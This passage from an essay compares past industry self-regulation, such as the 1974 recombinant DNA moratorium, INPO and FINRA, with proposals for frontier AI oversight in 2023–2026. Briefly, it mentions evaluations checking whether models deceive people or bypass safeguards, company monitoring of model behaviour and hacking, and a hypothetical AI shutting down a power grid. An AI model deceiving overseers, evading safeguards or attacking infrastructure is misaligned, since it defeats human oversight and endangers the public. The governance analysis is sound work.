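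Accounts disagree on when the laboratory realised its mistake. Yi gives 4 February, and says the researchers went on working with the clones afterwards. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, gives 1 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after the head of his department had discussed the matter with NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with another plasmid, which NIH certified on 18 April. Cook-Deegan describes the second plasmid as technically inferior and less safe.

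The laboratory's directors announced their success at a press conference on 23 May and did not mention the breach, which became public only that autumn. By then other scientists had noticed how quickly the team had finished after the second plasmid was certified, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking much longer over similar experiments. Some people suspected that the published experiment was not the one the team had done. The breach created no known hazard, and the direct penalty was the loss of some clones and a few weeks' work.

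An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The young scientists there were competing intensely to be first.

NIH was harsher with Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had served on the committee that proposed the guidelines. Someone accused Thomas of doing experiments in a laboratory with too little containment. An environmental group asked NIH for his records, and NIH found that it had no signed agreement from him to follow the rules. In December 1977 it withheld his recombinant DNA funds (Dahl, 1977, *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds From Professor Who Filed Late Form*). NIH later restored the money, and Harvard's investigators concluded that Thomas had violated no safety guideline, according to The Harvard Crimson.

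So NIH treated a real breach that led to a famous result more leniently than what may have been only missing paperwork. But the Thomas case showed other grant holders that NIH could stop a scientist's funding, and outsiders helped uncover the facts in both cases.

### Why the pause held

The biologists of 1974 had little to gain from breaking the pause, so G in the earlier inequality was small. The pause covered only a few kinds of experiment, and they expected to discuss it again within months. A scientist who complied could still do related work and publish it.

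The field was also small, and its leaders joined the call to stop. Berg, Cohen and Boyer all signed the letter, so the people best able to continue the experiments had publicly promised not to. By contrast, most signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development did not run an AI laboratory. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace quotes, thinks a voluntary agreement would be far harder to reach in today's larger and more commercial field.

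It probably also helped that scientists depended on a few funders, chiefly NIH. Baltimore recalled that NIH then provided more than 90 per cent of research money, and that the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute followed its lead. Federal grants made up more than half of Harvard Medical School's budget, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA for Love of Money* (1976). This dependence explains compliance with the guidelines better than it explains the moratorium, because NIH did not make the pause a condition of its grants. However, its director promised prompt action on the Berg committee's recommendations before the letter was published, and few scientists would have wanted to defy their main funder.

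Scientists also had a shared reason for restraint, because one accident, or even a public impression that they did not care, might have led Congress to regulate them all. At Asilomar the South African biologist Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, repeatedly warned that the government would step in if the meeting did nothing.

### The patent filed during the moratorium

Yi's history shows that a common objection to applying the case to AI, that hardly any money was at stake, is only partly true.

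In May 1974 Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's technology licensing, read in the *New York Times* that bacteria might one day make insulin. He persuaded a reluctant Cohen to seek a patent on the cloning method. Cohen submitted the invention to Stanford's licensing office on 24 June, a month before the Berg letter appeared with his and Boyer's signatures. Stanford applied for the patent in November, midway through the pause.

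The application caused trouble almost at once. Stanford's attorney asked the scientists who had worked on the experiments to confirm that they were not co-inventors, and two of them, Morrow and Robert Helling, refused. Morrow wanted to know how anybody could patent work that NIH had largely funded. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported on a discussion in Berg's office about how it would look for Stanford to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Those at the discussion considered abandoning the application. Berg worried that publicity would distract the conference from safety, and most attendees seem not to have heard about the application. Helling asked Cohen about it at the conference, but Cohen would not discuss it.

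Yi concludes that the moratorium failed to address the commercial motives already emerging. This is a fair criticism, but the patent doesn't show that anyone cheated. It covered experiments that Cohen and Boyer had finished before the pause, and Stanford could file it without any of the deferred ones. Insulin was the product that most excited investors, and the Berg letter only asked people to think carefully before cloning animal genes. There was money to be made from the technology, but very little of it depended on the experiments that the biologists gave up.

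The commercial stakes rose after Asilomar. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and the new rules did restrict the cloning of mammal genes. The UCSF breach followed within a year. One case is not enough to prove that commercial pressure caused the breach, but the biologists' restraint in 1974 is weak evidence of how they would have acted if the pause had kept them from developing a valuable product.

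### How the rules reached companies

The guidelines applied to people and institutions that took NIH money. Genentech and other private companies could legally ignore them, and critics expected some would.

Grace reports that companies apparently always complied. Berg thought they did so more strictly than almost any university because their laboratories and factories stood in the middle of towns, where neighbours could have picketed them or forced them to close. Companies could also afford secure buildings. But these are again the recollections of Berg and Baltimore, and nobody seems to have audited the companies.

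The National Library of Medicine says instead that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their own powers to compel the few private laboratories to obey, but it gives no example. A 1985 legal analysis that Grace quotes found that the guidelines bound only grant holders, through their contracts, so compulsion was probably patchy at best.

Some of the pressure was local. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted certain recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for three months, and later extended the ban to six. It appointed a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. After 75 hours of testimony, the board unanimously decided that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In February 1977 the council made almost all of the board's recommendations law.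 A city can apply such a law to laboratories with or without federal funding.

Members of Congress also introduced at least a dozen bills, none of which passed. One proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. The library attributes their failure to divisions within Congress, whereas Berg thought politicians lost interest in a ban once Genentech had shown that the technology would make money. He gave particular weight to the company's first sale of shares, but that came in October 1980, when most of the bills had already failed.

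Stanford also offered to control companies through its patent licences. Cohen told a meeting in 1976 that the university would require industrial licensees to follow the NIH guidelines, and a company that lost its licence could not legally use the method. But Reimers had admitted privately in 1974 that the main safeguard was the responsible conduct of scientists, and Yi finds little evidence that patents controlled anything in the race to produce insulin.

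Genentech found a way around the strictest rules. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, the most secure kind, so Boyer hired chemists to build an artificial gene instead. The guidelines did not cover this because they addressed the risk from unknown fragments of animal and virus DNA, and chemists know exactly what an artificial gene contains. Genentech's method therefore also avoided much of the hazard, which is roughly what a good safety rule should encourage. The company had made insulin in bacteria by September 1978, ahead of its academic rivals.

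### Who decided what counted as a risk

At the opening session of Asilomar, Baltimore ruled out discussion of genetically engineering people and of using the technique in weapons. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who would control and benefit from genetic engineering, but decided against it. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complains that the organisers concentrated on the hazards of experiments that scientists already wanted to do, that few participants came from the health sciences, and that none represented environmental interests. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, told the scientists that the balance of risk and benefit was a decision for society.

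There are good grounds for this criticism. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. At the first Asilomar meeting, in 1973, a Yale researcher suggested that five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives that cancer research would save, and the people who might have died were not there to respond.

Berg and Baltimore reply that the conference succeeded because it stuck to questions that scientists could answer. They note that similar meetings on stem cells made no progress because people disagreed about religion and ethics rather than laboratory safety. Berg also argued that human genetic engineering was still far off in 1975, while the experiments were about to begin. The Cambridge board gives the scientists some support on safety, since its members were ordinary residents who examined the question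 for months and reached almost the same answer. NIH added members of the public to its advisory committee in 1978. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had doubts at first but came to think that the change calmed the politics.

None of this answers Signer, who wanted to ask whether people should do genetic engineering at all. But a short pause in a few hazardous experiments could hardly have settled that question, and taking up more subjects might well have prevented any agreement.

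### Whether the pause was needless

Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". He had reason to be unhappy about the consequences, because the scientists had helped start a national argument by announcing that their own work might be dangerous. Berg spent much of 1977 trying to stop laws he considered disastrous. He declined to answer when a television interviewer asked him that year whether he regretted speaking out.

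The feared epidemics never happened. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. He accepted that he and his colleagues had overestimated the risks, but said that they had no data at the time and that caution was sensible.

Berg has the stronger argument. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small, and this one delayed most laboratories by months or a couple of years. Some biologists, such as Bernard Davis of Harvard, argued at the time that altered bacteria would be too feeble to spread, but they could not yet prove it. The scientists also relaxed their rules as evidence came in, which is evidence against the common worry that a temporary restriction will become permanent.

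However, because the danger was not real, nobody found out how the biologists would have behaved if it had been. Grace doubts that they would have stopped work in a large part of their field because of a moderate suspicion of danger, given how much they wanted to continue their work and keep the government out. They agreed to wait seven months for a meeting that most of them expected to let them continue.

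### The influenza pause of 2012

A second group of biologists voluntarily stopped work almost four decades later. By 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. An American advisory board feared that terrorists could copy the method and asked the teams to omit details from their papers. Baltimore told Grace that deciding what influenza research to publish was one of the few modern problems that might suit an Asilomar-style meeting.

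In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and more than 30 other influenza researchers announced that they would pause work on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Like the Berg letter, their statement covered a narrow set of experiments and came from the scientists doing them. They too depended mainly on public funders and had few commercial rivals. They promised only 60 days but extended the pause, which lasted a year. No breach is publicly known.

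The timing was less impressive than in 1974 because both teams had already finished the disputed experiments. They published their results in full during the pause, after the advisory board had reconsidered. The researchers gave up follow-up work, whereas Berg's group had asked people to stop before most of the worrying experiments had begun.

The scientists ended their voluntary pause in January 2013, saying that work should resume in countries that had settled their safety rules. Those with American funding had to wait until the US government issued its rules the following month. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, about three times as long as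 the scientists' own pause.

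## The case for a self-regulator backed by the state, and what AI companies have set up

The influenza pause was no longer purely voluntary by the time it ended. Governments had some part in the other precedents too, though their power to step in varied a great deal.

| Precedent | State power behind it |
|---|---|
| INPO | The NRC licenses every commercial reactor and can shut it down |
| Responsible Care | Environmental and safety agencies enforced the ordinary law, but no agency enforced the code |
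| Recombinant DNA moratorium | No agency could enforce the pause, though NIH paid for most of the research and Congress could have legislated |

Some people conclude from this that AI companies could police one another, but only with a government behind them.

### Why the threat has to last

Neil Gunningham and Joseph Rees made the classic argument in *Industry Self-Regulation* (1997) that self-regulation seldom lasts without a standing threat of government action. Rees had already written the admiring book on INPO, and both still thought an industry could develop something like a conscience. But a company's interests and the public's overlap only partly. Once people stop thinking about the last disaster, extra care starts to look like a needless expense, and few executives will keep paying for it just to avoid their peers' disapproval.

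The threat of legislation works better on an industry than on any one company. In the example from the first section, a company gained $500 million by breaking a safety rule and expected to lose $200 million from the added risk of a disaster. Suppose Congress might also respond to breaches with a law costing each of the five companies $10 billion, and each breach makes the law 2 percentage points more likely. The company now expects to lose another $200 million, or $400 million in all, so it still breaks the rule. If all five companies break it, each gains $500 million but expects to lose $2 billion.

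The threat of regulation is therefore another kind of shared fate, and it leaves each company with the same temptation to cheat. It gives the five companies a good reason to agree on a body that can punish them, but that body's own sanctions have to deter the cheating.

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) used records of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. These results suggest that close monitoring supports self-regulation better than explicit threats do.

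The threat can also fade because self-regulation appears to be working. The Canadian chemical association cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members, and NRC officials now mention the nuclear industry's good record when they discuss lighter inspections.

### How FINRA compels stockbrokers

American stockbrokers have a self-regulatory body backed by law. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit, which the firms fund, that oversees about 3,000 brokerage firms and more than 600,000 brokers. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. FINRA dates from 2007, when the main association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

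Since 1983 almost every firm that trades securities with the public has had to belong to FINRA or its predecessor. FINRA writes rules for its members, but most of them take effect only after the SEC has published them for comment and approved them. FINRA's examiners inspect the firms. If they find a violation, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm, and bar an individual from working for any member. The firm or individual can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can penalise it for failing to enforce its rules.

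This deals with the problem of members who resign to escape punishment, because a broker that leaves FINRA loses its business. A utility that left INPO would put its insurance at risk. The threat of exclusion matters more than the fines. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading company Robinhood $57 million, then its largest fine. In the earlier example, a body that caught half of all breaches needed a penalty of at least $600 million, more than ten times as much.

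Supervision can also protect self-regulators from antitrust law, which often prevents rivals from punishing one another. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975) the Supreme Court held that brokers could not be sued under antitrust law for agreeing on commission rates, because Congress had given the SEC the power to review those rates. Similar protection would help AI companies that fear lawsuits over joint safety rules. But the brokers' price-fixing had cost investors money for generations, and it ended only when the SEC abolished fixed commissions that same year.

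In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market hardly ever quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The SEC investigated and found in 1996 that the brokers' association, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to police its own dealers. The association had to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Without the SEC's supervision, the investors who were harmed could only have complained to an organisation that the dealers influenced.

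The SEC makes mistakes too. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA, and neither FINRA nor the SEC stopped his fraud before it collapsed in 2008, although the SEC had received detailed warnings. FINRA said the fraud was in Madoff's investment advice business, which was outside its authority.

The law may also limit how severely a private body can punish companies. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a company out of the market might similarly need an official to confirm its harshest decisions.

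### The Frontier Model Forum and the promises of 2023

AI companies began with a much looser body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum funds safety research and publishes advice on good practice, and in 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. This resembles the way INPO circulates news about near-misses, but the Forum has no inspectors, gives no grades and cannot punish anyone.

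Five days before the Forum's launch, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included having people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

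The administration presented the promises as a first step. It announced at the same time that it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), records that the companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Under a generous exemption, commitments that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the best model the company had already produced.

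The executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their safety tests. President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, and Congress passed no law to replace the promises. The threat of regulation therefore gave companies less and less reason to keep their promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signers on how far their public conduct matched the eight commitments. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those that signed later scored lower on average than the original seven.

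The scores give credit only for what a company has made public, so a company that protects its weights well but says nothing publicly about it would score zero. The gap between early and late signers is consistent with some companies having joined mainly for their reputations, but several later signers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, were not developing frontier models, and some of the commitments suited them poorly. Even so, a company could ignore a commitment entirely and remain on the White House's list.

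### Hassabis's proposal of 14 July 2026

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, brought the idea of copying FINRA to the centre of the debate this summer. His paper *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body under federal oversight. Industry would probably provide most of its money, because testing needs expensive computers and staff whom AI companies would otherwise hire. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download.

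The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit such models for review up to 30 days before release. Reviewers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every three months. Once the process had proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis would apply the rules to foreign and open models too, and exempt models below the frontier.

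Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) highlighted another proposed power, coordinating a slowdown across the industry. Deutscher's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that Hassabis had already discussed the plan with the White House, European officials and rival laboratories, and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year.

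In the voluntary stage the plan is not much stronger than the promises of 2023, since a company that disliked a result could release its model anyway. The compulsory stage would be far stronger than anything INPO can do. A model that failed its review would be barred from the American market, which is close to what FINRA does when it expels a broker. The plan's strength therefore depends almost entirely on the move from the first stage to the second, which only the government could make.

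Hassabis also expects the title of frontier laboratory to carry prestige. But a company would earn it by building a powerful model, whether or not the company was careful. During the voluntary stage, the public might mistake the title for a sign of safety, much as outsiders could not tell Responsible Care's drifters from its leaders.

The administration took the idea seriously at first. Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing.

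### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI said on 15 September that it was developing the idea of a standards body for AI with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

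Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted federal supervision. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the federal body, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went any further.

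Gunningham and Rees would recommend the reverse order of events. The utilities founded INPO while a commission was calling for stricter federal rules, whereas the AI companies asked the government for a supervisor and it declined to provide one.

The authority would have several jobs:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
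- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

Accrediting auditors may be the most useful of these, because it would stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor. The founders had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members of the working group thought the center had too few resources.

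The founders had announced no powers of enforcement and had not settled the terms of membership. They did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers, although the standards could apply to these later if their models crossed the threshold. If the authority began this way, its rules, like those of Responsible Care, would not apply to companies outside it. But its likely first members are among the leading developers, so it would cover much of the most advanced work.

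The founders seem to have wanted leaders whom outsiders would trust. According to 李, they discussed Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy in the Biden White House. They also considered Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list.

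Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories on 13 September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting the largest companies write them. Others feared that the authority would become a barrier to open-source developers. The history of brokers' commissions shows that this fear has some basis. A standard that cost $50 million to meet would be a minor expense for Google but could put a small rival out of business.

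One person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum's work raised a different doubt, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating yet another organisation. The Forum's aims already include safety and common standards, and three of its four founders are the companies planning the new authority.

### What six companies signed on 29 September

Five days after that report, the heads of the major AI companies met Trump at the White House, and six companies signed a short agreement. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a document that Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred term for AI of every kind. Both names refer to the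 same agreement, with the same date and signers.

The signers were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some reports list xAI as SpaceX, which it has been part of since February 2026.

The companies committed to adopting controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to giving the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessment, and each company would have a committee of independent board members review its progress.

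The agreement originally contained no dates. The companies agreed on dates with the government's AI task force, and the White House published them on 3 December. The most recent account is Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, dated 6 December.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
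| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum company standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check on progress |

The promises have dates, so they are easier to check than those of 2023. Anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditor has no deadline for finishing, and a company has promised only to aim for the date set for the board meeting.

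Each company can also write its own standards, so an auditor might confirm that a company follows a weak one. Responsible Care's outside audits probably achieved little for a similar reason. The Standards Authority could supply a common standard and accredit the auditors, but under its planned timetable it may not exist until after the companies have hired their auditors.

The agreement does have one clear advantage over the Standards Authority in that it includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the federal body. The two companies may well have signed because the terms were so mild. Zuckerberg told reporters that the agreement was a start and would not be the only thing the companies ever did.

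### What the government could do to a company that broke its word

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. Trump said the authorities would catch people who misused AI, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. These agencies investigate crimes and foreign threats, and it is not a crime for a company to miss a voluntary deadline.

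The task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He ran the SEC, which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the model well. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. That might give the Standards Authority the official standing it lacked in September, though permission from a task force is much weaker than an act of Congress that requires companies to join.

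When the task force began work in October, it told laboratories to report incidents in which their models misbehaved and warned that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The 120 days run out in February 2027.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation. If companies believe this, they have a reason to meet the deadlines. But Trump still opposed federal legislation when the companies signed, and House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus in Congress elusive. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the president's terms to the companies as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and policing themselves. Those terms seem to carry little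 standing threat of regulation.

### Would a supervised body be independent?

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy examined Hassabis's plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Between them, they have advised the government on AI and worked in its intelligence service. They think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable, but that whether it survives its first crisis will depend on its design.

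They worry most about funding. They compare an AI evaluator funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to avoid this by giving public members a majority on its board, but they warn that these members' own interests can shift until the board loses sight of the public's priorities.

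They would therefore have people without industry funding define what counts as safe and as properly tested, have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, and have separate organisations carry out the evaluations.

Utilities funded INPO, yet it twice gave Peach Bottom its lowest rating, which suggests that industry funding does not always make a self-regulator lenient. But INPO could draw on decades of shared engineering practice to decide what a well-run plant looked like. The standards for AI are in dispute, so it matters more who pays the people writing them.

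The three authors also doubt that other countries would accept an American body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. They argue that the American public would not trust it either if it tested only for the dangers that companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Covering those subjects would be difficult. The organisers of Asilomar reached agreement by keeping the agenda narrow, and an evaluator might never finish a report if it had to judge a model's effect on inequality.

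The body's early access to every leading model would also make it a prime target for foreign spies. FINRA's examiners have never had to protect secrets of that kind. The paper also raises questions about whether companies would have to grant access and whether anyone can yet measure a model's dangers reliably.

### Private standards without a federal regulator

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to the supervisor rather than to the funding. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the president since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June. Treasury's version of an AI watchdog would report to an official the president could dismiss at will, so an administration could use safety reviews to help a friendly company or hurt one it disliked.

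If Gadinis is right about the ruling, it also affects the older precedents, because the SEC and the NRC are federal agencies too. A self-regulator can hardly be more independent than the agency that approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

Gadinis would build on what companies already do. The large laboratories publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities that would stop a launch, and outsiders such as METR and Britain's AI Security Institute have tested models before release. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 cases in its internal review of sensitive uses since 2019, and once refused to put live facial recognition on police body cameras. But Gadinis says companies cannot provide for themselves independent proof that they followed their own procedures. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to be a check on its chief executive and failed. Gadinis therefore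 wants a written standard and a corps of auditors to verify that each laboratory meets it.

Accounting is the model for this kind of self-regulator. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and they ran it among themselves for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise the standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a board of full-time members replaced the committee. Members had to cut ties to their firms, and a separate foundation paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had the power to veto appointments to the governing body, but no other power. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

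This addresses the problem of independence well, but the industry still needed the state. The club reformed because it wanted something that a government agency had, and the standards matter because governments require companies to use them.

The auditors themselves are a worse precedent. Until 2002, American accounting firms policed one another through peer review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report within weeks of the bankruptcy of Enron, whose books Andersen had audited. Congress responded by creating a board, under the SEC, to inspect the auditors of public companies. Four or five AI auditors that all depended on the same six clients would probably need a similar inspector.

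Gadinis's example does show that the state's part can be small. An agency could recognise or refuse to recognise a private standard without reviewing any model itself, which would leave a president fewer chances to meddle in a particular release. The agency would still have to attach some consequence to recognition, such as eligibility for government contracts, or companies could ignore the standard.

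The libertarian Cato Institute is more comfortable with a voluntary arrangement. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the September agreement in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, while accepting that it leaves questions open. A voluntary standard is quicker to change than a statute, which is useful in a field where tests go out of date within months, but it is also the easiest arrangement for a company to leave.

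### Whether self-regulation is enough

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that self-regulation is not enough to get AI laboratories to make decisions in the public interest. Bill Gates also said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive and British deputy prime minister, criticised it in Amsterdam at about the same time. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions, and that reducing the harm would therefore take legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race itself.

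Pascal's point holds even if companies don't cheat. Members of a self-regulator with perfect inspectors and heavy fines would still choose its rules, and they would sensibly choose those whose benefit to the members exceeded their cost. In the first section's example, a breach cost the five companies a combined $1 billion in expected losses. If it also cost the public $20 billion, a rule that prevented it at a cost of $3 billion would be well worth having, but the companies would not adopt it.

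The SEC can change FINRA's rules as well as approve them, which partly remedies this. The Standards Authority, as its founders planned it in September, would have no overseer with that power.

Defenders of self-regulation can fairly reply that in practice the alternative in Washington is often no rule at all. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency is in place, and John Thune, who leads the Senate's Republicans, wants an office that could block a model's release. Gadinis rejects both proposals because the president would control the new bodies. Private standards could begin to work while that debate continues, provided companies did not use them as a reason to end it.

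State law now provides a modest backstop. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. A company cannot opt out of this law as it could resign from the Standards Authority. But the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than the $500 million a company gained by breaking the rule in the earlier example.

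## Do AI companies suffer for each other's accidents?

A $1 million penalty will not worry a company that spends billions of dollars on computers. With so little law to back up self-regulation, AI companies will restrain one another mainly if they fear the loss that a rival's disaster would cause them. This loss is L in the first section's inequality. The utilities thought it was enormous after Three Mile Island, and several writers think it is large for AI companies too.

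### The case for shared fate

Trout, whose employer insures AI risks but did not fund the research, has worked out the argument in the most detail. Trout thinks that for everyday faults, each company's reputation depends largely on its own products. People who use a chatbot regularly can see how often it makes things up. Businesses find it harder to foresee what a system will do across their operations, but insurers now sell cover for small and medium accidents, and a policy is some evidence of quality.

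Customers cannot tell in advance which company will have a rare disaster. No AI company has had one yet, so Trout looks at other industries. Demand for air travel fell after fatal crashes. After the Fukushima disaster, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years, regardless of who owned them. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that Fukushima also halted the nuclear revival many people had expected in the United States, although cheap natural gas probably did at least as much. Trout fears that an AI disaster could bring on another "AI winter", a period when the field loses funding and interest, which would hurt the careful companies along with the careless one.

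Even a very large L would not restrain a company that saw no danger in its actions. Trout describes an idealistic founder who wrongly believes that a new system is safe and releases it for everyone's benefit. As the number of companies grows, so does the chance that at least one will make this mistake, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. If each company had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23 per cent with five companies and 40 per cent with ten. Sharing test results would do more to prevent this mistake than any penalty.

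In October 2026, Bhardwaj wrote in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest AI companies are hostages of one another, using the utilities' own phrase. Bhardwaj worries that an AI system might shut down an electricity grid or a city's water supply, and urges the companies to act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. But Bhardwaj also says that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. This competitive pressure raises G, the gain from cutting corners, so companies can be hostages in this sense without having any extra reason to be careful.

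Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, study aviation and nuclear power, where industry bodies have been key to improving safety. They draw four of their eight lessons from nuclear power and conclude that voluntary initiatives can do important work in AI by using the companies' expertise and money. They address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators, so they evidently do not expect the companies to manage alone. Their choice of industries helps show how a successful body works, but it is less useful for judging how often companies that suffer for each other's accidents create one, since the oil industry also had a shared disaster and built a much weaker body.

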